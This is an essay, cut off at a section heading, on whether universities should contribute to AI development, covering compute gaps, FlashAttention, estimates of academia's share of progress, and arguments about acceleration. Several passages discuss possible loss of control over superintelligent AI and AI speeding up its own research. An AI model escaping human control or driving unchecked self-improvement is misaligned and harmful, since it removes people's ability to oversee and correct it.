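# Should Universities Help Develop AI or Stay Out of It?

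## What it means for a university to take part in AI development

Universities did much of the research that modern artificial intelligence (AI) is built on, and their staff and students still add to it, although companies now build nearly all of the most capable systems. Academics and AI researchers disagree about whether universities should keep contributing. Some want them to do far more. Others argue that making AI more capable brings a possibly catastrophic technology closer, and that anyone free to refuse such work should do so.

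Universities usually face this question in smaller decisions. A university board has to decide whether to approve a computing cluster or sign a research agreement with an AI company. A laboratory head has to tell a doctoral student whether a thesis on cheaper ways to train language models is a good idea.

The argument for taking part is that the people who build a technology settle many of its defaults, such as what data it collects and which tests it must pass, before any regulator sees it. Schneier and Sanders (2025) argue more generally in *Scientists Need a Positive Vision for AI* that scientists can influence where the technology goes because they are close to it. If universities leave, firms that answer to investors will carry on and make those choices without them. The argument for staying out is that nobody yet knows how to keep control of a system much more intelligent than people,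 and every advance towards such a system leaves less time to find out. Helping to set the rules would do little good if no rule that anyone can write would make the system safe.

### Six forms of taking part

Academic work on AI takes at least six forms, which differ in cost and in how much they add to the technology.

1. Training large models. The university itself gathers the chips, data and engineers and produces a model. The price keeps most of them out. Google spent almost $200 million on computing for its Gemini Ultra model in 2023, according to Klyman, Bao and colleagues (2024), in *Expanding Academia's Role in Public Sector AI*, who compare the cost of one such model to a whole university's annual operating budget.
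2. Publishing new methods. A research group finds a better way to build or train models and describes it where anyone, including a company, can take it up. AlexNet, the image-recognition system that set off the deep-learning boom in 2012, came from the University of Toronto.
3. Releasing datasets and software. Other developers train on the data, measure their models against the test questions or build on the code.
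4. Safety research and testing. Researchers study why models misbehave, how to control them and what dangerous things they can do. Some of what they learn also makes models more useful, which is why this work belongs on the list.
5. Educating people whom companies hire. In 2011 new AI PhDs were as likely to go into academia as into industry; by 2020, Klyman and colleagues report, nearly 70 percent went to the private sector.
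6. Lending a name or premises to a company partnership. *AI+HW 2035* (2026), a paper on AI and computer hardware, recommends more of these: joint arrangements between universities and cloud-computing firms, which government agencies would help negotiate, and industry-sponsored research programmes that outlast a one-time grant.

A university can do some of these activities and refuse the rest, but the easiest ones to refuse may matter least. If its board turns down a computing cluster the university could barely afford, while its doctoral graduates keep leaving for OpenAI and Google, the university still makes most of its contribution to AI.

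Whether to use AI in lectures, marking or administration is a separate dispute within universities. The International Association of Universities devoted its general conference in November 2026 to AI. The programme in IAU Horizons' *The Value of Universities in the Era of Artificial Intelligence* (2026) is mostly about adoption and teaching, though the keynote speakers also had to consider what role universities ought to play in shaping the technology. The two disputes overlap in places. Olivia Guest and Iris van Rooij, cognitive scientists who oppose the uncritical adoption of AI in universities, point out that the AI industry pays for a good deal of academic AI research. Guest, quoted in Digital Humanities Now, compares this with the university research that tobacco companies once subsidised and then cited as evidence that their products were healthy. Her comparison is relevant to company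 partnerships but has little to do with whether a lecturer should let students use a chatbot. A professor could consistently ban chatbots from her seminar while publishing new methods for training AI.

### Compute, capabilities and acceleration

A frontier model is one of the most capable general-purpose AI models at a given time. Developers train such a model by adjusting its parameters, which are billions or trillions of internal numbers, to improve its outputs. Training compute is the amount of arithmetic this takes, measured in floating-point operations (FLOP). DeepSeek-R1, a Chinese model from early 2025, took about 4 × 10²⁴ FLOP. Training compute for notable models has doubled roughly every five months, according to *Who Gets to Do Computing Research?* (2026), a paper on access to research resources.

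Capabilities research is research whose main effect is to let AI systems do more, or do the same with less computing power. The thesis on more efficient training would count, even if the student only wanted to run experiments on the department's few chips, because a company with a hundred thousand chips could use the same method. Acceleration occurs when such work makes AI reach a given level of capability sooner.

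*Against racing to AGI* (2025), a paper on competition to build artificial general intelligence (AI that matches people across the board), argues that AGI would be more dangerous if it arrived sooner. It distinguishes the capability frontier, the level that the best systems have reached, from the safety range, the span of capability over which existing safety methods work. Many of those methods, including tests for dangerous abilities, work only up to a certain level of capability. Faster development pushes the frontier towards the edge of the range and, other things being equal, makes researchers less likely to extend the range in time. Fierce competition makes this worse by drawing labour away from safety. The argument does not apply to work that extends the safety range faster than it advances the frontier.

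David Krueger, a machine-learning professor at the University of Montreal and the AI institute Mila, told Canadian members of parliament that present tests can show that an AI system is dangerous but not that it is safe. He expected superintelligence, meaning AI far more capable than people, in about five years if nobody intervenes, and warned that an international effort to prevent it will take time. Some people inside AI companies agree about the danger. In September 2026 Evan Hubinger, who leads alignment science at Anthropic (research on making AI systems pursue the goals their designers intend), put the chance of AI killing everyone within a decade above 10 percent. He added that his company had no plan yet for aligning superintelligence, as Axios reported in *Labs are begging for someone to slow the AI race* (2026). Such estimates are personal judgements, but they are not rare. In a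 2023 survey of researchers at leading AI conferences, 38 percent gave at least a one-in-ten chance to an outcome as bad as human extinction, supposing that someone builds AI that outperforms people at every task.

Many researchers reject the argument, though they dispute different steps of it. Some deny that the catastrophe is a serious prospect. The computer scientist Andrew Ng once likened worrying about it to worrying about overpopulation on Mars, a remark Krueger recalls with some bitterness in *Diary of a Doomer*. Arvind Narayanan, who wrote *AI as Normal Technology* with Sayash Kapoor, holds that society adapts to AI and can adapt AI in turn. In *What will be left for us to work on?* he grants that AI is advancing very rapidly at software engineering and at AI research itself, but focuses on the factors other than capability that govern its use. Scepticism seems to be more common in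 universities than in companies. *AI Researchers' Views on Automating AI R&D and Intelligence Explosions* (2026) found that all the interviewees at frontier companies took seriously the idea of AI speeding up its own development, while academics tended to doubt it. Company staff explained the difference by saying they had watched earlier objections fail, while the doubters said that companies which depend on investors have reason to exaggerate. Both explanations could be right, and neither settles how large the risk is.

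Others accept the danger but think that delay could make it worse. A reader of a 2023 post on the forum LessWrong argued that capabilities research should be done now, while computing power limits its speed, because a field that waits may later advance in one sudden burst, with no time to turn the new understanding into safety. If that is correct, academic capabilities research is a safety measure. Another reader replied that the argument depends on guessing which shortages will limit progress in capabilities and in safety, and in what order. That objection seems fair. The case for delay also rests on an assumption, but a weaker one, that safety researchers will make use of the extra time.

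### Where universities stand now

Industry produced 87 of the 95 notable AI models recorded for 2025, or 91.6 percent, according to the *AI Index Report 2026* from Stanford's Institute for Human-Centered AI. OpenAI accounted for 19 of them. Universities produced one model on their own, five were joint work between industry and academia, and two came from elsewhere. Universities took part mainly as partners, with Tsinghua University in Beijing credited on four models and the University of Illinois on three.

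The research group Epoch AI compiles the underlying list by hand, choosing models that advanced the state of the art, drew many citations or had historical significance. The list therefore does not include every model, and the count for any one year can change because Epoch keeps adding older models. Still, the shift from academia to industry is clear. Academia released more notable models than industry did until 2014. In 2023, industry released 51 and academia released 15, and Epoch found no notable academic models for 2024.

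Computing power explains much of this. In December 2024 Klyman and colleagues wrote that companies had more than a thousand times as much of it as universities. Their examples were purchases of the H100, then Nvidia's best chip. Harvard had bought 384 and the University of Texas at Austin planned to buy 600. Princeton announced an order of 300 in the same week that Meta announced one of 350,000. That comparison is now two years old. By the end of 2025 the world's AI chips had the computing power of about 17 million H100s. That total had grown 3.3-fold a year since 2022, so a university would have had to more than triple its cluster every year just to keep its share. Most academics work on a far smaller scale than these clusters suggest. In a 2024 survey cited in *Who Gets to Do Computing Research?*, the typical academic AI researcher could use about four chips at a time, and 85 percent had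 no budget for renting more. One exception is Switzerland, where the national supercomputing centre offers academics more than 10,000 H100s.

These figures describe the training of large models and have little bearing on the other five forms. A department with four chips can still publish a method that companies adopt and send its graduates to work for them. Safety testing may not need a budget as large as a frontier lab's either. *The Concentration of Artificial Intelligence in Big Tech* (2026), a study of corporate power over AI and human rights in Europe, calls for universities to have enough capacity to test companies' claims and identify risks without depending on the firms they are examining.

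### The main positions

Klyman and colleagues, including the Stanford computer scientist Fei-Fei Li, argue for full participation. They want academia to take a leading role in developing frontier AI, partly so that people outside the companies understand it and partly so that students can learn how such systems work without joining a company. They also expect well-equipped academics to advise government more neutrally than corporate lobbyists do. Stanford HAI's *Universities Must Reclaim AI Research for the Public Good* also argues for full participation.

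Nate Soares is president of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a non-profit that studies the dangers of advanced AI. In *Request* (2023), the post that prompted the exchange about delay, he asked everyone who pushes the capabilities frontier for its own sake to stop, but he did not ask for a permanent halt. He exempted people whose safety research advances capabilities as an unwelcome side effect, and encouraged research into how existing models work. A university that followed this request would participate selectively, keeping its safety group but closing its project on stronger models. Readers quickly saw that the exemption for side effects is easy to claim, since hardly anyone thinks of their own work as harmful.

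A university that abstained fully would close its AI safety group along with its other AI development work. The Scientific American opinion article *AI Safety Research Only Enables the Dangers of Runaway Superintelligence* argues that even safety research advances the dangerous technology, and calls for AI development to stop until society has properly discussed safety.

Krueger's position on universities is harder to determine. Krueger (2026) calls for an international ban on developing more powerful AI systems, and he told Henri Mattila, in *Preventing Apocalypse or a Political Power Grab?*, that the simplest way to enforce one would be to get rid of giant AI data centres, advanced chips and the means of making them. Both demands are addressed to governments. He comes closest to discussing universities' role in an interview with Trazzi (2023), *David Krueger on AI Alignment in Academia,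 Coordination and Testing Intuitions*, where he says that any agreement to leave some path of development alone would need support from many people in academia. Krueger, himself a professor with doctoral students, is asking for that support, but he does not ask universities to withdraw from AI research in any of these sources.

Few people have argued for abstention by universities in particular. Soares wrote to individuals, and the AI company staff who signed a letter in July 2026 wanted the US government to help develop the means of pacing frontier AI (Fortune, 2026). *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence*, a treaty for states drafted by MIRI researchers (Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, 2026), would ban research that leads towards superintelligence and monitor any cluster larger than 16 H100s or the equivalent, including Princeton's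 cluster of 300. But the treaty would bind every laboratory at once, which is a different proposal from one university stopping alone. The case against academic participation therefore has to borrow from arguments about companies, and some parts of those arguments don't fit universities well. A computer science department is not racing a rival for revenue, but it publishes most of what it finds, so its discoveries reach every developer, unlike a company's secrets.

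The borrowed arguments also tend not to distinguish between individuals and institutions. Jacob Coxon, an Anthropic researcher, left the company in September 2026 because he did not want to contribute to its race with OpenAI, and he needed nobody's agreement to do so. In *Are large language models worth it?*, the security researcher Carlini (2025) asked an audience of language-model researchers whether they should be creating these systems at all, which is also a choice each of them could make alone. Researchers fairly often say they would act on such a choice. Of the machine-learning researchers surveyed for *Ethics and Governance of Artificial Intelligence* (2021), 31 percent said that they would resign, or threaten to, if their organisation decided to work on lethal autonomous weapons.

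A university's board makes decisions for people who may disagree with it. It can vote to decline a partnership or a computing cluster. But to stop a professor from publishing a new training method, it would have to restrict her freedom of research, which requires a much better reason than turning down a contract does. Academics might tolerate a milder restriction, since 59 percent of respondents in the same survey supported review before publication for work with some chance of causing harm.

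## How university research reaches the most advanced AI systems

University research reaches the most advanced AI systems by four routes: published methods, datasets and software, benchmarks (standard tests on which developers compete), and the people companies hire. Researchers have made some progress in measuring how much published methods contribute, but they have barely begun to measure the contribution of trained people, which may well be larger.

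### FlashAttention

In *FlashAttention*, Dao, Fu and colleagues (2022) described a faster way for chips to carry out a central step in language models. Four of the five authors were at Stanford and the fifth was at the University at Buffalo. About two years later, Meta released Llama 3, which used their method. Llama 3 is open-weight, meaning anyone can download and run its trained parameters.

A language model breaks text into tokens, which are words or pieces of words. In a step called attention, it scores how relevant each token is to every other. A text of 1,000 tokens needs a table of a million scores, and doubling its length quadruples the size of the table.

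Chips can do arithmetic faster than they can fetch the numbers. The A100, an Nvidia chip that many researchers used at the time, has 40 or 80 gigabytes of main memory, plus about 20 megabytes of memory right beside its processors that is roughly ten times as fast. Standard software spent most of its time moving numbers to and from main memory. It worked out the whole table of scores, wrote it to main memory, read it back to turn the scores into weights, wrote the weights out, and read those back to produce the result.

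FlashAttention never writes out the full table. It loads the inputs in blocks small enough for the fast memory and works out each block's contribution to the result. Working in blocks complicates softmax, the formula that turns scores into weights. The weight for a score x is eˣ divided by the sum of eˣ across the whole row, but the program doesn't have that sum until it has processed every block. So for each row it keeps the largest score so far, m, and the sum so far of e^(x − m). If a later block contains a larger score, m′, the program multiplies its earlier sums by e^(m − m′) to put them on the new scale. After the last block, it has the same answer as the standard method, with no approximation.

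Training needs the scores a second time, to work out how to adjust the parameters. FlashAttention recalculates them instead of storing them, which adds arithmetic but reduces the time spent waiting for memory. In one test on GPT-2, an OpenAI model from 2019, the arithmetic rose from 66.6 to 75.2 billion operations, but traffic to and from main memory fell from 40.3 to 4.4 gigabytes, and the step took 7.3 milliseconds instead of 41.7. Training GPT-2 from start to finish was up to three times as fast as with existing software.

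FlashAttention computes attention exactly, so a developer can swap it in without changing anything else about the model. Most earlier attempts to speed up attention approximated the scores, and many reduced the arithmetic without saving time. Dao and colleagues also released their code, so companies did not have to write their own version from the paper. *Not All Attention Is Equal* (2026), a survey of attention methods, reports a speed-up of two to three times over standard software. Dao has since published a successor to FlashAttention that divides the work better among a chip's processors.

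### How many methods come from universities

*Compute Requirements for Algorithmic Innovation in Frontier AI Models* (Barnett, 2025) provides the best count of such cases. Barnett, who works at MIRI, listed 36 pretraining methods used in two leading open-weight models, Llama 3 and DeepSeek-V3. Pretraining is the long first stage in which a model learns from an enormous body of text. He traced each method to the paper that introduced it and estimated how much computing its experiments took. He labeled seven of the 36 methods (19 percent) academic.

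| Academic method | Year | What it does | Hardware used, in H100 equivalents |
|---|---|---|---|
| Warp specialization | 2014 | Gives different jobs to different groups of threads on a chip, so that fetching and calculating overlap | 0.005 |
| Byte-pair encoding | 2015 | Splits rare words into common fragments, so that a limited vocabulary covers any text | 0.02 |
| AdamW | 2017 | Improves the rule for adjusting parameters during training | 0.3 |
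| RMSNorm | 2019 | Keeps the numbers inside the network within a steady range, at low cost | 0.15 |
| FlashAttention | 2022 | Computes attention with less memory traffic | 2.5 |
| Context parallelism | 2023 | Divides one very long text among many chips | 400 |
| Annealing on high-quality data | 2024 | Finishes training on the best data | Not given |

A university can contribute to frontier models with far less computing power than it takes to train one, because most of these methods took very little to develop. The experiments in the FlashAttention paper took about 6 × 10²⁰ operations, less than a six-thousandth of what it took to train DeepSeek-R1. Barnett concludes that a limit of eight H100s, which fit in a single server, would have ruled out only about half of the 36 methods. That share is approximate because he has no hardware figure for 13 of them. Of the other 23, 14 fit within the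 limit, and so do five of the seven academic methods. Context parallelism is the exception, since it needed hardware equal to about 400 H100s, slightly more than Harvard had bought by the end of 2024.

A university may also contribute without meaning to. The 2014 paper on warp specialization described software for simulating combustion chemistry, and a university that had banned all AI research that year would have had no reason to stop this work.

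The academic contribution seems to be shrinking. Four of Barnett's ten methods from before 2020 are academic, compared with three of the 26 since then. Experiments also require more computing. Excluding methods that needed almost none, the number of operations used to develop a new method has grown about 2.5-fold a year, and the amount of hardware about 2.1-fold. If that continues, the median method in 2028 will need around 1,000 H100s, more than any of the American university clusters mentioned earlier. Barnett's figures leave out failed experiments, so they understate how much computing researchers used. But researchers with less hardware might have found ways to get the same result with less computing.

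Part of the decline could arise because developers tend to cite their own colleagues. Five of the 17 methods Barnett lists for DeepSeek-V3 are DeepSeek's own. He also assigns each paper to a single sector, even when people from both contributed. He marks LLM.int8(), a way of running models with less precise numbers, as industry research, although its first author was a doctoral student at the University of Washington. He marks the paper behind annealing as academic, although researchers at Apple and the Toyota Research Institute worked on it. He could not examine the closed models of OpenAI, Anthropic or Google, which publish far less about their methods.

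The restriction to pretraining probably matters more. After pretraining, developers train a model further to follow instructions and reason through problems, and academics have done a great deal of work on this. Direct preference optimisation, a simple way to train a model on people's judgements of which answer is better, came from Stanford in 2023, and Meta used it on Llama 3, but it is not on Barnett's list. *The Role of Computing Resources in Publishing Foundation Model Research* (Hao, Huang and colleagues, 2025) gives some idea of how much else is missing. It covers about 6,500 conference papers on large general-purpose models from 2022 to 2024, of which 4,851 had a senior author from academia and 1,425 had one from a company. Only 13 percent of the papers were about pretraining. The rest were mainly about adapting or running models, so a count restricted to pretraining leaves out the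 stages that most of the published research is about.

### Better methods against more computing power

A count of methods gives no idea of how much they improved the models. Mertens, Fischl-Lanzoni and Thompson (2026), in *Is there "Secret Sauce" in Large Language Model Development?*, tried to separate the effect of better methods from that of larger training runs. They collected 809 language models released between October 2022 and March 2025, with each model's training compute and its score on MMLU-Pro, a broad test of knowledge and reasoning. Then they fitted this equation, in which y is the score as a fraction:

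ln(y / (1 − y)) = constant + b × log₁₀(compute) + period effect + developer effect + remainder

The period effect measures shared algorithmic progress, meaning better methods, available to all developers, that give the same capability with less computing power. The developer effect measures what one company does better than others. A tenfold increase in compute raises the left-hand side by 0.79. A model released in the latest period rather than the earliest gains 0.69, the same as from about 7.5 times the compute (0.88 of a tenfold increase on a log scale).

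Over the same period, the compute used to train the highest-scoring model rose nearly 5,000-fold, from Llama 2 to OpenAI's GPT-4.5. Mertens and colleagues attribute 80 to 90 percent of performance at the frontier to scale. They relied on an outside estimate of GPT-4.5's training compute because OpenAI has not published the figure. Scale still mattered most when they excluded every model whose compute estimate came from that source.

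The 7.5 figure is less certain than it looks. The results for the 122 models from ten major developers imply a shared gain of only about 2.2, which is statistically indistinguishable from no gain. For the 61 largest of those models, the implied gain is about 50. That is a small sample, and I would not rely on either number, but shared progress could clearly have mattered much more or less than the 7.5 figure implies.

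In *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI*, Gundlach, Fogelson and colleagues (2025) trained small language models with and without particular innovations and measured how much compute each innovation saved. Most saved little. RMSNorm and its relatives, better optimisers and several other changes together gave less than a tenfold improvement, and they helped large and small models about equally.

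Two changes worked differently because their benefits grow with the size of the training run. One was the move from an older network design, the LSTM, to the Transformer, which underlies today's language models. The other was the discovery that developers had been making models too large for the amount of text they trained on, which led to the "Chinchilla" rules for balancing the two. Gundlach and colleagues estimate that these changes account for 88 percent, on a logarithmic scale, of the efficiency gains they could reconstruct up to 2023. Both came from Google or its subsidiary DeepMind.

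Their own models had at most 29 million parameters, so the estimate for large models is an extrapolation. If it holds, most of the academic methods in Barnett's list are useful refinements, and the biggest advances came from companies. It also suggests that a university department with four chips could invent something as important as the Transformer and see only a modest improvement in its own tests.

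### An estimate of the academic share

These results allow a rough calculation. Gains from better methods and from more compute multiply, so a fair way to divide the credit is to take logarithms, which turn the product into a sum. The share of shared progress in the combined gain is then:

log 7.5 / (log 7.5 + log 5,000) = 0.88 / (0.88 + 3.70) ≈ 19 percent

If academics supplied 19 percent of shared progress, an estimate based on Barnett's seven out of 36, they supplied about 4 percent of total progress, because shared progress was itself 19 percent of the total. The two percentages match by coincidence. Academics' share of the total would be just under 2 percent with a shared gain of 2.2, and about 6 percent with a shared gain of 50.

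The calculation gives all 36 methods equal weight, but Gundlach and colleagues' results suggest that their value is far from equal, with the Transformer alone accounting for most of the progress in that study. Weighting the methods by importance would lower the academic share. It would also raise the question of who deserves credit for the Transformer, whose designers built on the attention mechanism that Yoshua Bengio's group at the University of Montreal published in 2014. Barnett's count does not credit the earlier work behind a method.

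Mertens and colleagues calculate compute from a model's number of parameters and the amount of text it trained on. If FlashAttention lets a company train on more text with the same chips, their calculation credits the benefit to computing power rather than a better method. Gundlach and colleagues make a similar point, that FlashAttention saves time and energy without reducing the number of operations. Thirteen of Barnett's methods likewise perform the same mathematics more efficiently, and three of them are academic. The 81 percent credited to computing power therefore includes the contribution of some academic work.

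The two studies also cover different periods. The methods Barnett lists go back to 2014, while Mertens and colleagues measured improvement from late 2022 onwards, when developers already had byte-pair encoding and AdamW. Only two of the seven academic methods appeared after late 2022. Older methods could still explain some of the later gains, because adoption takes time, but nobody has worked out how much.

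Using logarithms is itself a choice. It means counting a doubling of efficiency the same as a doubling of compute, whatever each one cost, and assuming that the two gains are independent. Gundlach and colleagues found that they are not, because the value of a method like the Transformer depends on how much compute is used with it.

The data also leave out reasoning models, which work through a problem at length before answering. Epoch AI's *Have AI capabilities accelerated* estimates that they improve roughly two to three times as fast as other models. These models now matter most, so a figure based on their predecessors could be badly out of date.

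The estimated academic share is higher for progress in reducing the compute models need. Among major developers, the compute needed to reach a low fixed score on MMLU-Pro fell 50-fold over the period, with shared progress and companies' private methods contributing about equally. On the same assumptions, academics' share of that reduction would be about 9 percent. Models that need less compute spread existing capabilities to more people, including those who would misuse them, which is a different concern from faster progress in the most advanced systems.

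### Datasets and benchmarks

The 4 percent figure excludes benchmarks and counts datasets only where a developer cited one. The paper behind annealing, for example, came out of DataComp-LM, a project to find better training data for language models. DataComp-LM reported that its dataset made training ten times as efficient. Gundlach and colleagues are more cautious about data in general, noting that most of the older web datasets in the same study were within a factor of three of one another. Still, a threefold saving would exceed what they measured for almost any single change to the network itself.

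Academic software is scarcer. Only 1.5 percent of the papers Hao and colleagues examined were about toolkits, but one widely used piece of code can influence advanced AI systems more than hundreds of papers, as FlashAttention did.

Benchmarks contribute to AI systems less directly. A good one gives rival developers something to compete over and shows them which ideas work. ImageNet, a collection of labelled photographs that Fei-Fei Li and others built at Princeton and Stanford, became the basis of the annual contest that AlexNet won in 2012.

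Mertens and colleagues found a hint of this in results on MATH, a set of competition problems compiled by researchers at the University of California, Berkeley. On its hardest questions, shared progress was equivalent to having 11 times as much compute, compared with 7.5 times on MMLU-Pro. Models from the same developer also varied much more in how efficiently they turned compute into higher scores. Mertens and colleagues suspect that some developers were trying to improve mathematical ability in particular. That seems plausible, but mathematics might be easier to improve, and a benchmark can redirect effort from one ability to another without speeding up progress overall.

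### People

The estimate's largest omission is the people universities train. It gives universities no credit for a training method that a Stanford graduate invents at OpenAI and the company keeps secret, or for the engineers who made a 5,000-fold increase in compute usable.

By 2022, 71 percent of new AI PhDs were going into industry and 20 percent into academia, according to AI Index figures cited in *Quantifying the Knowledge Proximity Between Academic and Industry Research* (Zhao, Zhao and Zhang, 2026). The figures don't show what graduates did in those jobs or how much of that work depended on their university training. Some researchers work in both sectors. Dao, for example, became a professor at Princeton and chief scientist of Together AI, a company that rents out computing for AI.

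In their own research, Zhao and colleagues compared the methods, tools and datasets named in academic and industry papers on language processing from 2000 to 2022. They found that the two groups of papers had grown more alike, particularly after major technical changes. At those times, academia's lead as a source of knowledge weakened and ideas flowed more evenly between academia and industry. That fits the decline in Barnett's list. Data from papers is not much help in tracking people, because a researcher who joins a company and stops publishing disappears from it.

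A percentage for people can't be added to the 4 percent, because shares of credit need not add up to 100. A large training run may depend entirely on chips and also entirely on staff who know how to use them. The important question for a university is how hard its graduates would be to replace, which belongs with the effects of withdrawal. My guess is that training people is the main way universities contribute to frontier AI, because a large majority of new specialists go to companies and few recent methods come from campus, but the size of the contribution could be anything from modest to dominant.

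### When AI does some of the research

All these estimates describe a period when people did nearly all the research. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) suggests that this is changing. METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI models, spent 11 weeks examining Anthropic's internal data and interviewing its staff. METR's researchers estimated that Anthropic was improving its models' performance on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as it had between March 2024 and October 2025, though they would not have been surprised if the true figure were 1.3 or 3 times.

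They attributed about 80 percent of the speed-up to the use of AI, again with much uncertainty, according to Infobae's *Anthropic no ha puesto freno a la IA* (2026). They were confident that faster growth in training compute was not the cause. Anthropic's researchers mostly used the models as assistants, and fully autonomous research played a smaller part. In informal polls, some staff thought the latest model let them work up to 12 times as fast, but METR treated this as very weak evidence.

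If progress inside companies has doubled in speed while university research has continued at its old pace, the academic share has fallen from 4 percent to about 2 percent on the earlier assumptions. Academics can use AI too, and a company whose models can read and test ideas from thousands of papers might use more academic work than before. METR's researchers did not measure either effect. I still expect the share to shrink, because companies have far more computing power to run their AI researchers on and stronger models that nobody outside can use.

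Frontier labs also keep more of their findings private. Anthropic removed most of the evidence that METR found most informative, on the grounds that it could speed up other developers. Anthropic co-founder Sam McCandlish wrote in a statement that "most research happens within the frontier labs" (ETV Bharat, *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls*, 2026).

Each academic paper would be no less powerful if universities produced a smaller share of AI research. For example, a published method that cuts training costs by a tenth saves a company ten times as much once its training budget is ten times as large.

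## What difference one university's withdrawal makes

If a university stops contributing to AI, the effect on AI progress depends on how much of its work other people would do instead. The replaceability argument for taking part is that they would do nearly all of it. Thousands of researchers are looking for better ways to train models, so if one university declines to look for a method, a company or another university will probably find it a few months later. Refusing therefore hardly delays dangerous AI, but the university's researchers lose touch with the people who build the systems and lose any say in how they build them. On this view, a university worried about AI has more reason to stay involved than to leave.

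Whether that is right depends on how soon others would find the method, how much those few months matter, and whether the university's influence is any harder to replace than its research.

### Whether others would have done the work

In reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), people rate a model's answers and the developer trains it to give answers they would rate highly. Paul Christiano worked on RLHF at OpenAI between 2017 and 2020 as safety research. It also made language models more useful as products, and some people in AI safety thought the work had sped up a dangerous technology. *Thoughts on the impact of RLHF research* (Christiano, 2023) replied that RLHF was not yet very important to companies' income, since training a model to imitate good answers worked nearly as well. Christiano also argued that as RLHF became more valuable, it became more certain that someone would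 have developed it anyway.

He later estimated his own effect in a footnote, warning that he was guessing wildly. He thought he had been among the hundred people who did most to accelerate AI in those years, though not among the top ten. He thought he had perhaps sped up progress by a few tenths of a percent and brought powerful AI forward by a few days. The two estimates are consistent, since 0.3 percent of four years is a little over four days.

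One reader found this hard to reconcile with the success of ChatGPT, which in his view differed from GPT-3 mainly in its use of RLHF. Apart from Anthropic, whose staff had largely come from OpenAI, no other lab focused on capabilities had set up RLHF. He thought ChatGPT had done as much for AI capabilities as an extra $10 billion of investment. Christiano thought it mattered more that OpenAI had trained ChatGPT to converse directly with users and released it in a form that many more people could easily try. He thought people had underestimated language models and would soon have realized it anyway, probably when GPT-4 came out.

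The two disagreed less once they gave numbers. In the replies to *Thoughts on the impact of RLHF research*, the critic guessed that total investment in AI was between $200 billion and $500 billion, so his $10 billion was an increase of 2 to 5 percent. Christiano guessed that this would bring AGI forward by one or two weeks, and that skipping the ChatGPT release would have delayed it by one to four weeks. The critic later pointed to Microsoft's Bing chatbot, which he believed, based on someone else's guess, was trained with the next-best method after RLHF. It behaved so badly that he doubted it could be a viable product. If that guess was right, RLHF was harder to replace than Christiano had supposed.

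In *Don't accelerate problems you're trying to solve* (2023), staff at Conjecture, an AI safety company, objected to this whole line of reasoning. They argued that few researchers work at the cutting edge and that the market put little pressure on them before ChatGPT, so an idea that seems obvious to one person can go unused for years. Their example was chain-of-thought prompting, or getting a model to write out its reasoning step by step. They said players of the text game AI Dungeon had known the trick for a few years before it spread. A commenter doubted this history. He thought people inside the labs had discussed the idea many times, and that it caught on when models became good enough to benefit from it.

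Conjecture's point about weak competition is less persuasive now than it was for the years before ChatGPT. Companies have a strong financial reason to look for anything that makes training cheaper. If AI has roughly doubled the pace of progress at Anthropic, as METR estimated, a company like that needs about half as long to find what a university would have found. Universities are probably easiest to replace in developing methods like FlashAttention, which save money on every training run. Those methods also speed up AI most directly.

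### What a head start is worth

Conjecture also argued that because progress compounds, a slight push early on leads to much more progress later. A graph in its post showed a lethal AI arriving far sooner as a result. Conjecture added that if every safety researcher excused small accelerations, the accelerations would quickly add up.

Rohin Shah, a safety researcher who has worked at DeepMind, noticed that the push shown as small on the graph was worth a third to a half of all the time remaining. He also rejected the reasoning behind it. Suppose that capability grows in proportion to its current level:

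dC/dt = kC

C could stand for training compute multiplied by the efficiency of the methods, and k is the growth rate. Shah objected that compounding then adds nothing. An advance brings the date of dangerous AI forward only by as long as the rest of the field would have taken to make the same advance.

The solution of the equation is C = C₀e^(kt). An advance that raises capability by a fraction a changes this to (1 + a)C₀e^(kt), which equals C₀e^(k(t + s)) if

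s = ln(1 + a) / k

The new curve is the old one moved s years earlier. The vertical gap between the two curves grows, as Conjecture said, but the gap in time stays at s years, and time is what matters to anyone trying to solve the safety problem first.

Suppose, for illustration, that capability triples every year. A 2 percent advance then equals about a week of progress (ln(1.02)/ln(3) = 0.018 years), whether it comes one year or ten years before dangerous AI.

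Conjecture used money in its reply instead, arguing that a discovery that attracts $2 billion of extra investment now, growing at 20 percent a year, would be worth far more than $2 billion in ten years. It would be worth about $12 billion. But if the field started with $100 billion growing at the same rate, it would have $619 billion by then, and the discovery would still have added 2 percent. At that slower growth rate, the field takes about 40 days to grow 2 percent, so the discovery would put it about 40 days ahead both now and in ten years.

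Changing the assumptions can make the head start vanish or turn it into several weeks.

| What happens to a 2 percent advance | How much sooner a distant level of capability arrives |
|---|---|
| Nobody else finds it; capability triples yearly | 6.6 days |
| Nobody else finds it; capability grows tenfold yearly | 3.1 days |
| A rival finds it three months later | No sooner |
| A rival finds it three months later, but meanwhile it makes everyone's research 2 percent faster | 1.8 days |
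| Nobody else finds it, and it makes everyone's research 2 percent faster for the five years until that level would have arrived | About 6 weeks |

If a rival finds the same method three months later, the university has made AI slightly better for those three months but has not made later advances come any sooner. The effect lasts only if other researchers build on the method in the meantime. If it speeds up their work by 2 percent, they gain about two days of research over the three months, and they keep that lead after the rival publishes.

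The last row comes closest to what Conjecture feared. A method that makes experiments cheaper can speed up research as well as raise the level of capability, and a lasting increase in speed matters more the earlier it comes. FlashAttention probably did some of both. But a method can have this effect for five years only if nobody else would have found it in that time.

Another commenter suggested that Conjecture might be right if growth were faster than exponential. An early advance would then count for more than a later one of the same percentage. If the growth rate doubled each time capability rose tenfold, a 2 percent advance today would still be worth 6.6 days, but after capability had risen a hundredfold, the field would be moving four times as fast and the same advance would be worth only 1.6 days. Shah's rule still holds in this case. As long as the speed of progress depends only on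 the level of capability, an advance saves exactly the time the field would have needed to make it, and the saving does not grow afterwards.

A head start could also shrink. One participant in the Conjecture discussion guessed that making AI look a year more advanced now would bring later milestones forward by only half a year, because building chips and training researchers would still take time. A commenter from AI Impacts, a group that studies AI progress, had looked at data on advances in AI and other technologies. Large advances seemed to have no effect on the percentage rate of progress afterwards, which is evidence against a head start either shrinking or growing. However, the dataset was small, and the group had not done a rigorous statistical analysis.

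Conjecture was right that small accelerations add up, even if they don't compound. If a hundred people each brought dangerous AI forward by three days, together they would bring it forward by about ten months, although any one of them stopping alone would delay it by only three days.

### One university's share

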